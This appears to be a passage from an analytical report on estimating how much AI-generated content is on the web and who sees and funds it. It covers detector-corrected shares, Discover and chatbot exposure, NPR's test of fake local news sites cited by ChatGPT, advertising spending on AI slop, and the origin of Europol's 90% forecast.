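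Visokay and colleagues could narrow that range for about $150 by running Pangram 4 on 2,000 random English-only pages from August 2026. Pangram 4 almost never flagged the old pages, so if it still rarely flags human text, the share it flags would be close to a minimum for the true share. A result of 30% would support the current English-only estimate of 32.8%. If the result were 15%, the researchers would still need to find out whether Pangram 4 was missing AI text or Open Pangram was flagging human text.

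## Measuring how many people see the content

Even a perfectly corrected share of pages gives a page that nobody opens the same weight as one that millions read. Suppose the sites in the ten-site web get 10,000 page views a month: 9,000 at the newspaper, 500 at the Metro Business Post, 100 at the four small firms and 400 at the hobby sites. If visitors spread evenly over each site's pages, machine-written pages get 10.5% of all views, though they make up 20% of the pages. The next month, a recommendation feed picks up one of the farm's stories and brings it 20,000 extra views. The machine-written share of views rises to 70%, while the share of pages stays at 20%.

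Outsiders can't count page views across the web, so they use substitutes. They run test searches, watch recommendation feeds, estimate traffic, follow a panel of internet users or record which pages chatbots cite.

### Test searches

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined Google results for 31,493 search terms in ten categories. The agency collected the first two pages of results for each term in June 2025 and kept the English articles and lists. It ran them through Surfer's detector in 500-word chunks and counted an article as AI-generated if the detector classified more than half its text as AI-generated.

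By this measure, 14% of the articles were AI-generated, compared with about half of newly published articles in a separate Graphite study. Among articles ranked first, the share was 7%. For search terms that returned both kinds of article, Graphite also compared one randomly chosen article of each kind. The human-written article tended to rank higher, by more than chance could explain.

Graphite estimates that Surfer's detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human-written articles and misses 0.6% of AI-generated ones. With those rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction lowers the overall share of AI-generated articles from 14% to about 10% and the share in first place from 7% to about 3%. The correction makes the difference between top results and the rest look larger.

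The contrast between 14% and 50% is less reliable, because search results include articles from before ChatGPT. If half of the ranked articles were that old, the corrected AI share of the newer ones would be about 21%. Older sites have also had more time to collect links, so AI articles could rank lower even if Google ignored how they were made. Graphite warns that isolating one cause of a ranking is hard.

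A test like this also depends on the choice of search terms. Graphite counted each term equally, no matter how often people search for it. The share of articles that were more than 90% AI was 4.7% for news and 14.1% for productivity, so a different mix of subjects would have changed the total. On Bing, He and Govindan found at least one AI-dominant site in the top 20 results for about two thirds of their how-to searches.

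### What Google Discover recommends

Google Discover is harder to test because nobody types a query. It chooses stories for each user of an Android phone or the Google app based on their past activity, so researchers can't record a single ranking. Publishers instead buy estimates from companies such as Marfeel and Newzdash, which track the stories Discover shows.

Malcolm Coles, a consultant to British publishers, used both tools to find false stories near the top of the British feed in October 2025. Waugh (2025) reported in *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform* that one story, about new driving licence rules for people over 62, had an estimated 41 million views. Two others, about a higher pension age, had more than 10 million. The sites that published the stories had appeared almost overnight, so a survey of established news outlets would have missed them.

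Coles conceded that the tools are imperfect because each user sees a different feed, but said he had never known their figures to be too high. The top figure is equivalent to more than half of the British population, but it may count some people several times, and people can see a headline while scrolling without opening the article.

*Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings* (Waugh, 2025), a follow-up two weeks later, was no clearer about units. It described a story about free television licences as "visible to" 2.95 million people and one about bus passes as "viewed by" 1.85 million. Pangram classed the television story as fully AI-generated. Neither article mentions a test of the driving licence story, so its 41 million views are good evidence that a fake site can reach a huge audience but weaker evidence that AI-generated text can.

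Manach's French investigation began with the sites, so it has better evidence of AI use. By autumn 2025, he had found more than 75 AI-generated news sites in Discover's recommendations, 15 of them among its top 50 news sites. By December, 3% of his listed sites had reached the top 1,000. These belonged to 85 of the more than 200 publishers that Next (2025) had identified, so up to two fifths of the publishers had at least one successful site. An operator can tolerate many failed sites if one occasionally reaches a large audience.

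Manach told Waugh how operators improve their chances:

1. They buy an expired domain that Google News or Discover used to include.
2. They install a simple design that loads quickly on phones.
3. They generate several articles about whatever is popular on social media, each with a large picture and a clickbait headline.
4. They create an initial burst of clicks, which they call the "spark", by posting links in Facebook groups or buying fake traffic.

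Google said in November 2025 that it was working on a fix for this type of spam.

### Traffic estimates and browsing panels

Fake clicks complicate audience estimates based on visits, because a bot can look like a reader. Owners' figures are no more reliable, since a company such as Brown Brothers Media has a reason to boast about its page views.

Advertising data provide another rough measure. PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* describes Pushpaganda, a fraud operation that used AI-generated content to get into Discover and then tricked visitors into accepting notifications that delivered scams. HUMAN Security, which exposed the operation, counted 240 million bid requests from Pushpaganda's domains in one week. A bid request is a message offering an ad space to potential buyers, and one page view can generate many of them. The total would represent 12 million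 page views at 20 requests per view, or 2.4 million at 100, and some of those views could be from bots.

A browsing panel avoids much of this uncertainty by recording which sites a group of people visit. Médiamétrie, a French audience-measurement company, worked with Next and GESTE to study AI-generated news sites using its panel. They started with Manach's list of nearly 15,000 sites and kept those that panel members had visited between April 2025 and April 2026 and that had either appeared in Discover's top 1,000 or been recommended by Microsoft's news portal MSN. This left 232 sites, about 1.5% of the list.

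Those 232 sites had 23 million visitors in April 2026. GESTE describes this as nearly 40% of French people, but 23 million is closer to a third of the population, so the percentage presumably refers to a narrower group. The 232 sites are a very small part of the French list, and thousands of the others could disappear without noticeably changing what people read.

The figure includes everyone who visited at least once, so a person who opened one article by mistake counts as much as a daily reader. It also leaves out listed sites that people found only through search engines or social media, so in that respect it is a minimum for the sites on the list.

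Panels measure small sites poorly. If 20,000 members represented 60 million people, each member would stand for 3,000. A site with 1,000 visitors a month would usually show no audience, and in some months would seem to have 3,000. Thousands of such sites could together have a considerable audience, but the panel would measure each site's audience badly.

When researchers have no audience data, they can give more weight to pages on sites with many incoming links. Visokay and colleagues found less AI text on these sites, which suggests that it makes up a smaller share of what people read than of what exists online. But links are a less reliable guide to the audience of a fake news site than to that of an encyclopedia, because operators buy links and Discover can send millions of people to a site that hardly anyone links to.

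### Sources that chatbots cite

A content farm can also reach people through a chatbot that searches the web and summarises what it finds. *Rapport d'information sur la régulation de l'information dans l'espace numérique* (Lafon, Evren and Robert, 2026), a report for the French Senate, cites a Reuters Institute survey in which weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year. Only 4% of users said they always click through to the original article from a chatbot, compared with 19% from a search engine. A farm's claims can therefore reach many people who never visit its site, and a browsing panel would miss this exposure.

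In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often chatbots cite AI-generated pages. They took 432 questions on politics and health from a collection of real conversations with search chatbots, and 280 on the environment from users of a French climate chatbot. A program typed all 712 questions into the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and recorded the sources in the answers.

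The answers cited 26,266 different web addresses. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram labelled about 16% of these as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. Graphite had earlier asked two of the same chatbots 1,000 questions and tested only the articles and lists they cited.

| Chatbot | AI-generated share, Allaham and Diakopoulos | AI-generated share, Graphite |
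|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% | – |
| Gemini | 14.7% | – |
| Perplexity | 9.4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% | 18% |

The two studies' results differ partly because Allaham and Diakopoulos included every kind of page with readable text, such as government sites and Wikipedia. They also seem to have divided ChatGPT's 765 flagged pages by all 10,453 pages it cited, including those they couldn't read. If they could read the same proportion of ChatGPT's sources as of the full set, the flagged share of its readable pages would be about 10%.

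To see how Pangram performs on real sites, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI slop. Pangram classed 31.4% of the articles as human-written. If it missed the same proportion of AI text among the cited pages and never flagged human writing as AI, the true share of AI-written pages among those cited would be about 23%. But the researchers couldn't confirm that AI wrote all 105 articles. Some may have been copied from human reporters, in which case Pangram classed them correctly.

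The 16% is a share of distinct pages, not of citations, so a Wikipedia article cited in 50 answers counts the same as an obscure blog cited in one. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages, so the share would probably be lower if each citation counted separately.

Most of these pages may come from sites that aren't content farms. Pangram flagged text on Reddit, on the Times of India's site and on PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical papers. Of the 1,754 domains with at least one flagged page, about two thirds had exactly one. One of the largest sources, factually.co, calls itself an AI-powered research tool. To estimate the reach of content farms, researchers would still have to review the sites behind the flagged pages.

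Any such audit also goes out of date quickly. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable.

### NPR's test before the American midterms

In October 2026, the American public broadcaster NPR found ChatGPT relying on a network of sites that posed as local news and promoted mostly Democratic candidates. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) gives the example of the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about the congressional candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in his district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first and cited the Beacon.

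NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on 22 and 23 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, or 51%. Gemini never cited it and declined to answer seven questions. The sites didn't appear on Google's first page of results or in its AI summaries.

The 51% applies only to questions that NPR wrote, at least some of which were about candidates whom the sites covered, so it doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT cites fake local news in general. Few established outlets write about a city council candidate, so a site devoted to one has little competition. NPR also asked each question only once, and chatbots can give different answers to the same question. When NPR later repeated one query five times, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

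Google's clean result might have been different if the same test had been run three weeks earlier. In early October, VisionHeight, the security firm that identified the 37 sites in the network, found at least one of them on the first page of Google's results, above the election reference site Ballotpedia. Google said it had detected a policy violation and acted on it.

The evidence that AI wrote the sites is weak. VisionHeight said only that the volume of articles posted in batches suggested the operator may have used AI. The evidence that one operator ran the whole network and built it for chatbots is much stronger. All the sites went up on 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes of each other. The sites explicitly allowed AI crawlers, used question-and-answer formats and included files that listed their articles in plain text.

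The test is therefore better evidence about deceptive sites than about AI content farms. But it shows that a site needs little material to influence a chatbot's answer on a subject few others cover. A tracker that looked for high output would probably have missed the Beacon, and its 16 pages would make no difference to a survey of the web.

### What the platforms count

Platforms know how often they show each page, but they rarely publish these counts. In March 2024, when Google introduced its rule on scaled content abuse, it predicted that its latest changes would reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. In April it put the reduction at 45%. Google didn't publish a method that outsiders could repeat or the starting level, so the share of results with such content could have fallen from 20% to 11% or from 2% to 1.1%.

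Graphite's data can't settle the matter. It found that 12% of articles in Google's results were AI-generated in May 2024 and 14% in June 2025, but it used different detectors for the two samples, and both date from after the policy change. Google was also counting something different. In January 2024, it told reporters that it doesn't focus on whether a person or AI wrote an article, according to 404 Media's *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles*. Google could therefore remove a lot of human-written spam while the AI share of its results rose.

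Google told Waugh in October 2025 that it keeps Search "99% spam-free" and keeps the "vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover. The 99% could refer to results, searches or pages in Google's index. If 1% of results were spam and were spread at random, almost 10% of searches would have at least one spam link in the first ten results. The second claim could be true even if the driving licence story had 41 million views, because a feed can block a million fake stories and still show one of the remaining few to most of its users.

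Google's 2025 advertising report uses a clearer unit, pages, but Google gives no total to compare the 480 million with. Meta's figures have the same weakness. Meta said that in the first half of 2025 it acted against about 500,000 Facebook accounts for spam or fake engagement and removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated large content producers. Neither figure shows how much AI text those accounts posted or how many people saw it.

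Removals measure enforcement, and they depend on both how much bad content exists and how much of it the platform catches. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 of 2,000 farms in one year and 5,000 of 20,000 in the next. Removals rise fivefold, but the number of farms left rises from 1,000 to 15,000. Removals could also rise because the platform hired more reviewers, widened its rules or started counting pages instead of sites. They would fall if a new filter stopped operators from registering.

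YouTube publishes a more useful kind of figure, the "violative view rate", which is the estimated share of views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube samples videos, and its reviewers decide which ones are violations. In the last quarter of 2020, it put the rate at 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. The rate measures what people watched as a share of all views, but outsiders can't repeat the reviewers' work, and the rate doesn't count views of AI videos that break no rule.

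Science Feedback, an independent fact-checking organisation cited by Lafon and colleagues, found that AI-generated videos made up 19% of the misinformation it identified on YouTube and 24% on TikTok. These percentages don't measure how common AI videos are among everything people watch. Lafon and colleagues also note that YouTube recently withdrew from Britain's official television audience survey. This may make outside measurement harder.

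### Access to platform data

The European Union's Digital Services Act could let researchers replace some of these estimates with counts. Its data-access rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search and YouTube. Since October 2025, researchers studying a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections or public debate, have been able to apply to national regulators for these services' internal data.

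For content farms, the most useful data would be a random sample of the recommendations that Discover showed to users in one month, without the users' identities. Researchers could then judge whether each recommended site was a content farm. If 300 out of 10,000 recommendations led to content farms, farms would account for about 3% of what Discover showed, with a sampling margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. Researchers could make this estimate without knowing how many farms exist. If they also requested the number of views each site had before Google acted against it, they could find out whether enforcement came before or after most of the views.

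In such a request, the researchers must explain how the data relate to a risk in the EU, so they couldn't use the law to study the British feed. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Google describes Discover as part of Search but might still dispute whether a request for Search data covers it.

Chatbots may come under the same rules. OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. By mid-2026, the European Commission was close to designating ChatGPT as a very large platform or a very large search engine, according to Lafon and colleagues. Researchers could then request data on how many people saw an answer that cited a given site and how many clicked on the link. If a network like the Kalamazoo Beacon's appeared in a European election,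 they could count the voters it reached instead of relying on a test like the 37 questions used for the Beacon.

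## Following the advertising money

Advertisers hold some of the exposure data that platforms keep private. Programmatic advertising systems record where each ad appeared and what it cost, so researchers can estimate how much money reaches content farms. They can also identify farms that share an owner by tracing the accounts that collect the money.

### From the advertiser to the page

A shoe company that wants to reach runners gives a buying platform, such as The Trade Desk, a budget, a description of its audience and a maximum price. When somebody opens an article on a content farm, the rest takes a fraction of a second:

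1. Code on the page sends a request for an ad to an exchange, along with the number of the farm's publisher account.
2. The exchange offers the space to several buying platforms.
3. Each platform compares the visitor and the site with its advertisers' instructions and decides whether to bid.
4. The exchange picks the winning bid, and the shoe ad appears beside the article.

The payment then passes along the chain, and each company keeps a share. The table uses figures for early 2026 from ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026).

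| Company | Share of each dollar | How it could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Pays the dollar | Buy only on sites it has approved, or exclude known farms |
| Buying platform, including data and other charges | 14 to 18 cents | Decline to bid on the site |
| Exchange | 12 to 13 cents | Reject or close the publisher's account |
| Farm | 71 to 73 cents | – |

The ranges cover the more and less efficient halves of the advertisers who shared their data. A farm's real share may differ because the ranges leave out agency fees and nearly half the money went to internet-connected television. Google can fill several of these roles, so it has more than one chance to refuse.

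The platform and the exchange earn a fee when an ad runs on a farm and nothing when they reject the farm. The advertiser has the strongest reason to refuse but often knows the least about where its ads run. According to ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), the average campaign ran on 44,000 websites, far too many to check by hand. ANA recommended using lists of approved sites, since a few hundred sites can reach a large part of most audiences.

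Automatic filters don't help much because they are designed to catch fake visitors and ads that nobody can see, and none of the standard checks tests whether a person wrote the article. PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades 70% of the time* (2026) points out that farms pass because they load quickly, display their ads properly and avoid bot traffic.

In 2023 Google's policies barred ads on pages with "spammy automatically-generated content". MIT Technology Review's *Junk websites filled with AI-generated text are pulling in money* reported that Google removed ads from many farms after the magazine pointed them out, but ads were still running on one, a health site called Medical Outline.

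### When an article pays for itself

If an article costs one cent to generate and the site earns $5 per 1,000 views, or half a cent per view, the article pays for itself after two views. A farm that publishes 1,200 articles a day would spend $12 on them and need 2,400 views to get its money back.

Both assumptions look reasonable for plain text. Thai and colleagues spent about $530 on the EditLens dataset, which has at least 60,000 examples, or roughly a cent per example. ANA put the average open-market price in early 2026 at $3.58 per 1,000 ads. If the farm keeps 72% of that, it gets $2.58, so two ads per page would bring in just over $5 per 1,000 page views.

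Actual production costs are available for a network called AutoBait. In *DV Exclusive*, Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026) of the ad-checking firm DoubleVerify described more than 200 slideshow sites in the network, whose operators had left their prompts visible in the code. Each slide cost four cents to make, apparently for the picture, and the longest articles had 56 slides with up to eight ads on each.

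| | Assumed text article | AutoBait's longest slideshow |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | 1 cent | $2.24 |
| Ads in one complete reading | 2 | 448 |
| Income from one complete reading | 0.5 cents | $1.16 |
| Complete readings needed | 2 | 2 |

The slideshow costs 224 times as much as the text article, but both recover their costs after the same number of complete readings if every ad space sells at the average price. Few people click through all 56 slides, which is presumably why the prompts told the model to put "the most sensational or shocking points" first. If visitors leave after five slides, the slideshow needs 22 visitors to recover its cost, or 44 if only half the ad spaces sell. The ads also refresh every few seconds, which would lower these numbers.

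These figures leave out the cost of attracting visitors. If the operator buys traffic at five cents a click (another assumption), each visitor has to see about 20 ads before the farm makes any profit. Setting up a site also costs money. 404 Media paid $365.63 for an automated news site, built mostly by a freelancer on the marketplace Fiverr, and the site would have to show about 142,000 ads to earn that back.

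Total earnings are harder to estimate. Nagornov and colleagues attribute "tens of millions" of ads to AutoBait. Fifty million would bring in about $129,000, or roughly $650 a site, so the operators needed many sites to make a decent income. Another kind of network uses ads for AI companions to lure people to pages of machine-written text. DoubleVerify estimates that one such network could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* (2026).

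### The 141 brands

The best-known study of who pays for AI content farms, NewsGuard's *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* (Brewster, Fishman and Xu, 2023), reported that 141 major brands had advertised on them in May and June 2023.

Analysts in the United States, Germany, France and Italy examined 55 sites with programmatic ads from the 217 then on NewsGuard's list. They used several browsers, private browsing and virtual private networks, which make a visitor appear to be in another country. They took screenshots and kept only ads for companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. All 393 of these ads appeared beside articles that contained a chatbot error message. Google had served 356 of them, or 91%.

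The screenshots are good evidence that large brands' ads reached these sites, but they provide very little evidence of how much money was involved, since 393 ads at the 2026 open-market price would cost about $1.40. Brewster and colleagues don't give the number of pages the analysts opened, so we can't calculate how often an ordinary reader would have seen such an ad. That reader might also have seen different brands, because ad systems choose ads partly from a visitor's browsing history, which private browsing hides.

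The total of 141 brands also depends on how long the analysts looked, and more page loads would probably have turned up more. NewsGuard didn't name the companies, reasoning that they probably didn't know where their ads were running. It emailed 40 of them, and the four that replied declined to comment.

### How much advertisers spend

ANA measures spending directly from the records that buying platforms, exchanges and verification firms keep for each ad. Its estimates cover made-for-advertising sites, whether people or language models write them. ANA (2023) based its first estimate on $123 million that 21 companies spent on 35.5 billion ads. Made-for-advertising sites received 15% of the money and 21% of the ads.

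| Period | Share of spending on made-for-advertising sites | Advertisers supplying data |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to January 2023 | 15% | 21 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 2.3% | 23 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 0.8% | 21 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.39% | 21 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.4% | 35 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.1% | 66 |

The figures for the first half of 2025 come from Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. ANA (2025) called the third-quarter figure a record low. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reports results for the second quarter of 2026 but gives no newer share.

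The table shows a fall from 15% to about 1%, but its first and last figures aren't fully comparable. The 2023 study covered the open web, while the 2026 figure also includes connected television. Television took 47.5% of the spending and websites took 42.3%. If all the made-for-advertising money went to websites, the 1.1% of total spending would be 2.6% of web spending.

The newer reports also subtract losses in sequence, with made-for-advertising sites last, so an ad that nobody could see on such a site may count as "non-viewable" instead. ANA also seems to have revised its earlier figures. Its 2026 report puts the share at 0.4% to 0.6% throughout 2025, but Digiday reported 2.3% and 0.8% at the time. The difference may come from switching between medians and averages.

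The figures also depend on who takes part. In 2023, 67 companies volunteered but only 21 could obtain their own records. Advertisers who go to that trouble, and who see their results every quarter, are probably more careful than the rest. Yet Digiday reported that some of them were spending up to 28.7% of their budgets on made-for-advertising sites in the second quarter of 2025. The number of advertisers supplying data nearly doubled between late 2025 and early 2026, so the rise from 0.4% to 1.1% could partly reflect the newcomers' habits.

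I would be surprised if the whole fall were an illusion, 

but its true size is uncertain.

None of these figures measures AI-generated text. The 2023 study stopped collecting data two months after ChatGPT's launch, so language models can have written only a small part of the content that the 15% paid for. Since then, spending on made-for-advertising sites could have fallen while spending on AI content farms rose.

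### Spending on AI slop

The first estimate for AI content itself appeared in July 2026. TAG (2026), an advertising industry body that fights fraud, worked on it with ANA and the technology firm Fiducia. They defined "AI slop" as low-value content that AI mass-produces to make money, with little or no human input. The definition excludes AI-assisted articles that a person has edited and improved, and automatic summaries such as sports scores.

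Two companies looked for slop in the same advertising spending records. DeepSee classified whole domains, covering $34 million of spending, and estimated that 2.4% of it went to slop. Mobian evaluated individual pages as they appear in a browser, covering $14.8 million, and people checked the pages it flagged. Its estimate was 1.3%, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.98% to 1.56%. DeepSee's figure is far outside that interval, so the gap is due more to method than to chance. Exposure ranged from 0.11% of one advertiser's spending to 13.84% of another's.

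ANA valued the open-web market at $88 billion for 2022. If TAG's range applied to all of it, AI slop sites would receive between $1.1 billion and $2.1 billion a year, before fees.

TAG found that 88% of the slop also counted as made-for-advertising. At the upper estimate, this overlapping slop would receive 2.1% of ad spending, which is impossible if all made-for-advertising sites together receive only 1.1%. The most likely explanation is that the 1.1% figure includes television. TAG's description of the two levels as "on par" is therefore misleading. A made-for-advertising filter would still miss the other 12% of slop, and it would also block sites with no AI text.

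The analysis used data from early 2026 and identified 11,552 slop domains, nearly four times the 3,006 sites on NewsGuard's list in March. The slop domains were usually about parenting, recipes, hairstyles and personal finance, so most would fall outside NewsGuard's definition, which covers news and information sites.

A chart of DoubleVerify's figures, published by Flynn and Fischer, shows monthly ad requests to AI slop pages rising from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. Some of that rise could come from better detection. Even if every request in September had led to a sale at $3.58 per 1,000, the total would be only $3 million, while TAG's lower estimate implies about $95 million a month. DoubleVerify presumably sees only part of the market, and the two may also define slop differently.

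### Brown Brothers Media

Brown Brothers Media grew by buying sites that already had readers. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) traces the company back to the early 2020s, when it ran a few brands, several of which the three brothers had founded. As it automated more of its writing, it bought more titles, from established news sites to hobby blogs.

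The company bought sites including *Space Daily*, *Silicon Canals* and *VegOut*. Maggie Ortlieb ran *VegOut* for about ten years before selling it, and A.V. Club's *Read This* quotes her complaint that the new owners made it "just another AI-written content website". The company claims 50 million page views a month, which would put it ahead of the broadcaster NPR and close to *The Washington Post*. At the assumed rate of $5 per 1,000 views, that traffic would bring in $250,000 a month.

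Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google. Harrison Dupré and Christian found Brown Brothers Media's titles at the top of Google News' "For You" page, often with several versions of one story. When they contacted Google before publishing their investigation, it sent a generic comment and took no lasting action that they could see. Brown Brothers Media began deleting large amounts of content once the reporters asked questions. Google's response appeared to change after the article came out on 17 September 2026, and by 30 September Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing, at least temporarily. Lost traffic may have contributed to that decision.

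A tracker that looks only for newly registered domains would have missed every title the company bought. An advertiser with an approved list would also have missed *Space Daily* if somebody had added it to the list before the sale. TAG reported "effectively zero" slop among known publishers, but that result depends on whether a title still counts as known after its content has been replaced.

Lapsed domains create the same problem. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reported that many AutoBait addresses had once hosted legitimate content, including one tied to a financial blogger who had died. Trackers therefore need to recheck old sites when the owner or the publishing rate suddenly changes, and to save copies, since an operator can delete the evidence within days.

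### Counting owners through their accounts

Advertising income has to reach somebody's account, and the account number is often public. It can appear in three places:

- the page's code, which contains the site's AdSense number
- ads.txt, a public file in which a site lists the companies allowed to sell its ad space, with account numbers
- affiliate links, which carry a tag telling a shop whom to pay

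Suppose a tracker has listed six content farm sites. Sites A and B share an AdSense number, and B and C share an affiliate tag, so A, B and C probably have one owner. D and E share only the number of a reseller that handles thousands of unrelated sites, which doesn't show that they have the same owner. F shares no number with any of them. The tracker can report six sites and at most four operators. There may be fewer, because one person could own D, E and F and use a separate account for each.

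He and Govindan connected their eighteen single-author sites in this way. Counting operators separately from sites matters because a few operators can own most of the sites on a list, as Manach told Jordaan was the case with his. A changed account number can also alert a tracker to a sale like those at Brown Brothers Media.

Ads.txt files need particular care because anyone can copy one. Digiday reported that DoubleVerify had found 100 sites using copied entries to look like trusted publishers. In one network, Synthetic Echo, the files were almost identical, according to Mediaweek's *DoubleVerify flags over 100 cases of ads.txt abuse, warns industry*. That similarity suggests the fake sites belong together, but matching account numbers mechanically would also link them to the innocent publishers whose entries they had copied. The account number in a live ad request is better evidence of who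 collects the money.

### Farms that the money misses

Spending records can't reveal a farm that carries no ads. Some of the Storm-1516 propaganda sites on NewsGuard's list may never have needed advertising. Link sellers get their money from the owners of other websites, so it doesn't pass through an ad exchange. A new farm may also publish for weeks before an ad network accepts it, and a count based on ad accounts will miss it until it tries to earn money from ads.

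ANA's panel consists of large companies, so it misses farms funded by ads from small local businesses. The AI slop estimate covers only the open web, although TAG describes social media as the main and fastest-growing place for slop. One firm told TAG that 25% to 40% of the ad space around social video was unsuitable, but didn't say how much of that was AI content.

### Who sells the protection

Most of the organisations that measure this spending also sell ways to avoid it. NewsGuard disclosed in its 2023 study that it licenses lists of sites to advertisers. When it launched its detection service in March 2026, it cited the 141 brands again, almost three years after the screenshots, and offered advertisers the new data through platforms such as The Trade Desk. The AutoBait report ends with an advertisement for DoubleVerify's slop filter. DoubleVerify's rival Integral Ad Science released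 a similar product in May 2026. PPC Land noted that it worked only on English text at the time.

These companies have a reason to make the problem look large, and they have the best access to data about it. The AutoBait prompts are published in full, so readers can judge that evidence for themselves. DoubleVerify's claim that its clients are "fully protected" is much harder to check. Digiday's *AI Briefing* describes a report by the research firm Adalytics that questioned whether DoubleVerify's and Integral Ad Science's tools keep ads away from hateful or violent pages. Both companies attacked the report's methods.

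ANA's interests are more mixed. A high figure in 2023 helped it argue that advertisers should demand their own data, and a low figure in 2025 suggested that those in its programme were benefiting. TAG sells certification to advertising companies and depends on them for members, so it has reason to show both that slop is a problem and that the industry has it under control. Neither organisation has published the domains behind its percentages, so outsiders cannot check how many of them are really content farms.

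## Using the estimates in policy

Advertisers, lawmakers, search engines and funding bodies make different decisions about AI text, so an estimate that suits one of them can mislead another.

An advertiser that blocks content farms needs a list with few wrong entries, and has little use for a count of how many farms exist. If it spends $1 million a year on the open web, $13,000 of that goes to AI slop at TAG's lower estimate, and a list that blocks only half of the slop still saves $6,500. Each missed farm costs the advertiser very little, but a wrongly listed newspaper can lose income from every advertiser that uses the list. The advertiser should ask what share of the listed sites are mistakes and how fast the tracker fixes them.

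Lawmakers who want publishers to label AI text need to know how often publishers use it without disclosing it. The estimate that 24% of pages contain AI text does not measure this, because it includes both labelled and unlabelled pages.

A rule for search results or recommendation feeds should start from data on what people see, such as Médiamétrie's panel study of French visitors, because the number of farms is a poor measure of their audience.

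A budget request or a claim of growth needs at least two measurements made in the same way. NewsGuard announced that its count had more than doubled in a year, but it had also started using Pangram's software to find sites, so a ministry that doubled its budget in response might be reacting partly to a better search. Science Feedback (2026) measured misinformation on large platforms in Europe in two waves and got consistent results, but it added its indicator for AI-generated misinformation only in the second wave. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* still describes AI-generated misinformation as having grown rapidly, which may well be true, but one measurement can't show it.

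### The main figures side by side

| Source and figure | Unit | Denominator | Period | Detector | Correction for detector errors | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and colleagues: 3,006 | News and information sites | None | Found by March 2026 | Pangram, then analysts | Analysts remove false positives | Which sites an advertiser blocks |
| Truong: nearly 20,000 | Mostly French sites | None | Found by November 2026 | None | None | Warnings to readers, investigations of owners |
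| He and Govindan: 20.9% | Sites | Newly archived sites with at least 15 pages of English prose | January to July 2026 | Binoculars | None, so a minimum | How closely to check new sites |
| Visokay and colleagues: 23.6% | Pages | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text | Online in August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars | Yes | How to filter text for training language models |
| Pew Research Center: 10% | Pages | English pages in Common Crawl | Online in July 2026 | Open Pangram | None | Whether to pay for closer monitoring |
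| Graphite: 49.9% | Articles | New English articles with a date and article markup | Early 2026 | Average of three | False positives measured | Whether AI use by search-minded publishers is still rising |
| Russell and colleagues: 9.1% | Articles | Articles from 1,528 American newspapers | Summer 2025 | Pangram | None | Disclosure rules for newspapers |
| Graphite: 14% | Articles | English articles in Google results for 31,493 terms | June 2025 | Surfer | None (about 10% if corrected) | Search policy |
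| GESTE: 23 million | Visitors | Unclear | April 2026 | None | None | Rules for recommendation feeds in France |
| TAG: 1.3% to 2.4% | Advertising dollars | Open-web spending by the advertisers studied | Early 2026 | DeepSee and Mobian | People checked Mobian's flags | How much to spend on avoiding slop |

No row gives the total number of AI content farms on the web, and the rows can't be multiplied together to get it. He and Govindan's estimate of 20.9%, for example, applies only to new English-language sites with plenty of prose.

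### The forecast of 90%

The best-known number about AI content is a prediction, not a measurement. In its 2022 report on deepfakes, *Facing reality?*, the EU's police agency, Europol, wrote that experts estimated that "as much as 90%" of online content might be synthetic by 2026. The footnote cites only *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, a 2020 book by the writer and consultant Nina Schick, without a page number. A reader could easily assume instead that the number came from the more than 80 law enforcement experts Europol had consulted for its wider work on future technology.

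Schick has given the forecast in her own words elsewhere, both times about video. In *We need to talk about data*, an article that seems to date from 2020, she attributes it to "some experts" and concedes that it may be ambitious. She repeats it in a podcast interview, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), and twice calls it a "punchy stat".

| Version | Share | Of what | By when |
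|---|---|---|---|
| Schick, article | 90% | Video content online | Within five to seven years |
| Schick, interview with Wiblin and Harris | Up to 90% | Audiovisual content online | End of the decade |
| Europol | As much as 90% | Online content | 2026 |

Five to seven years from 2020 is 2025 to 2027, which may be how Europol arrived at 2026. Europol's version of the estimate covers all content instead of only video, and it omits Schick's doubts.

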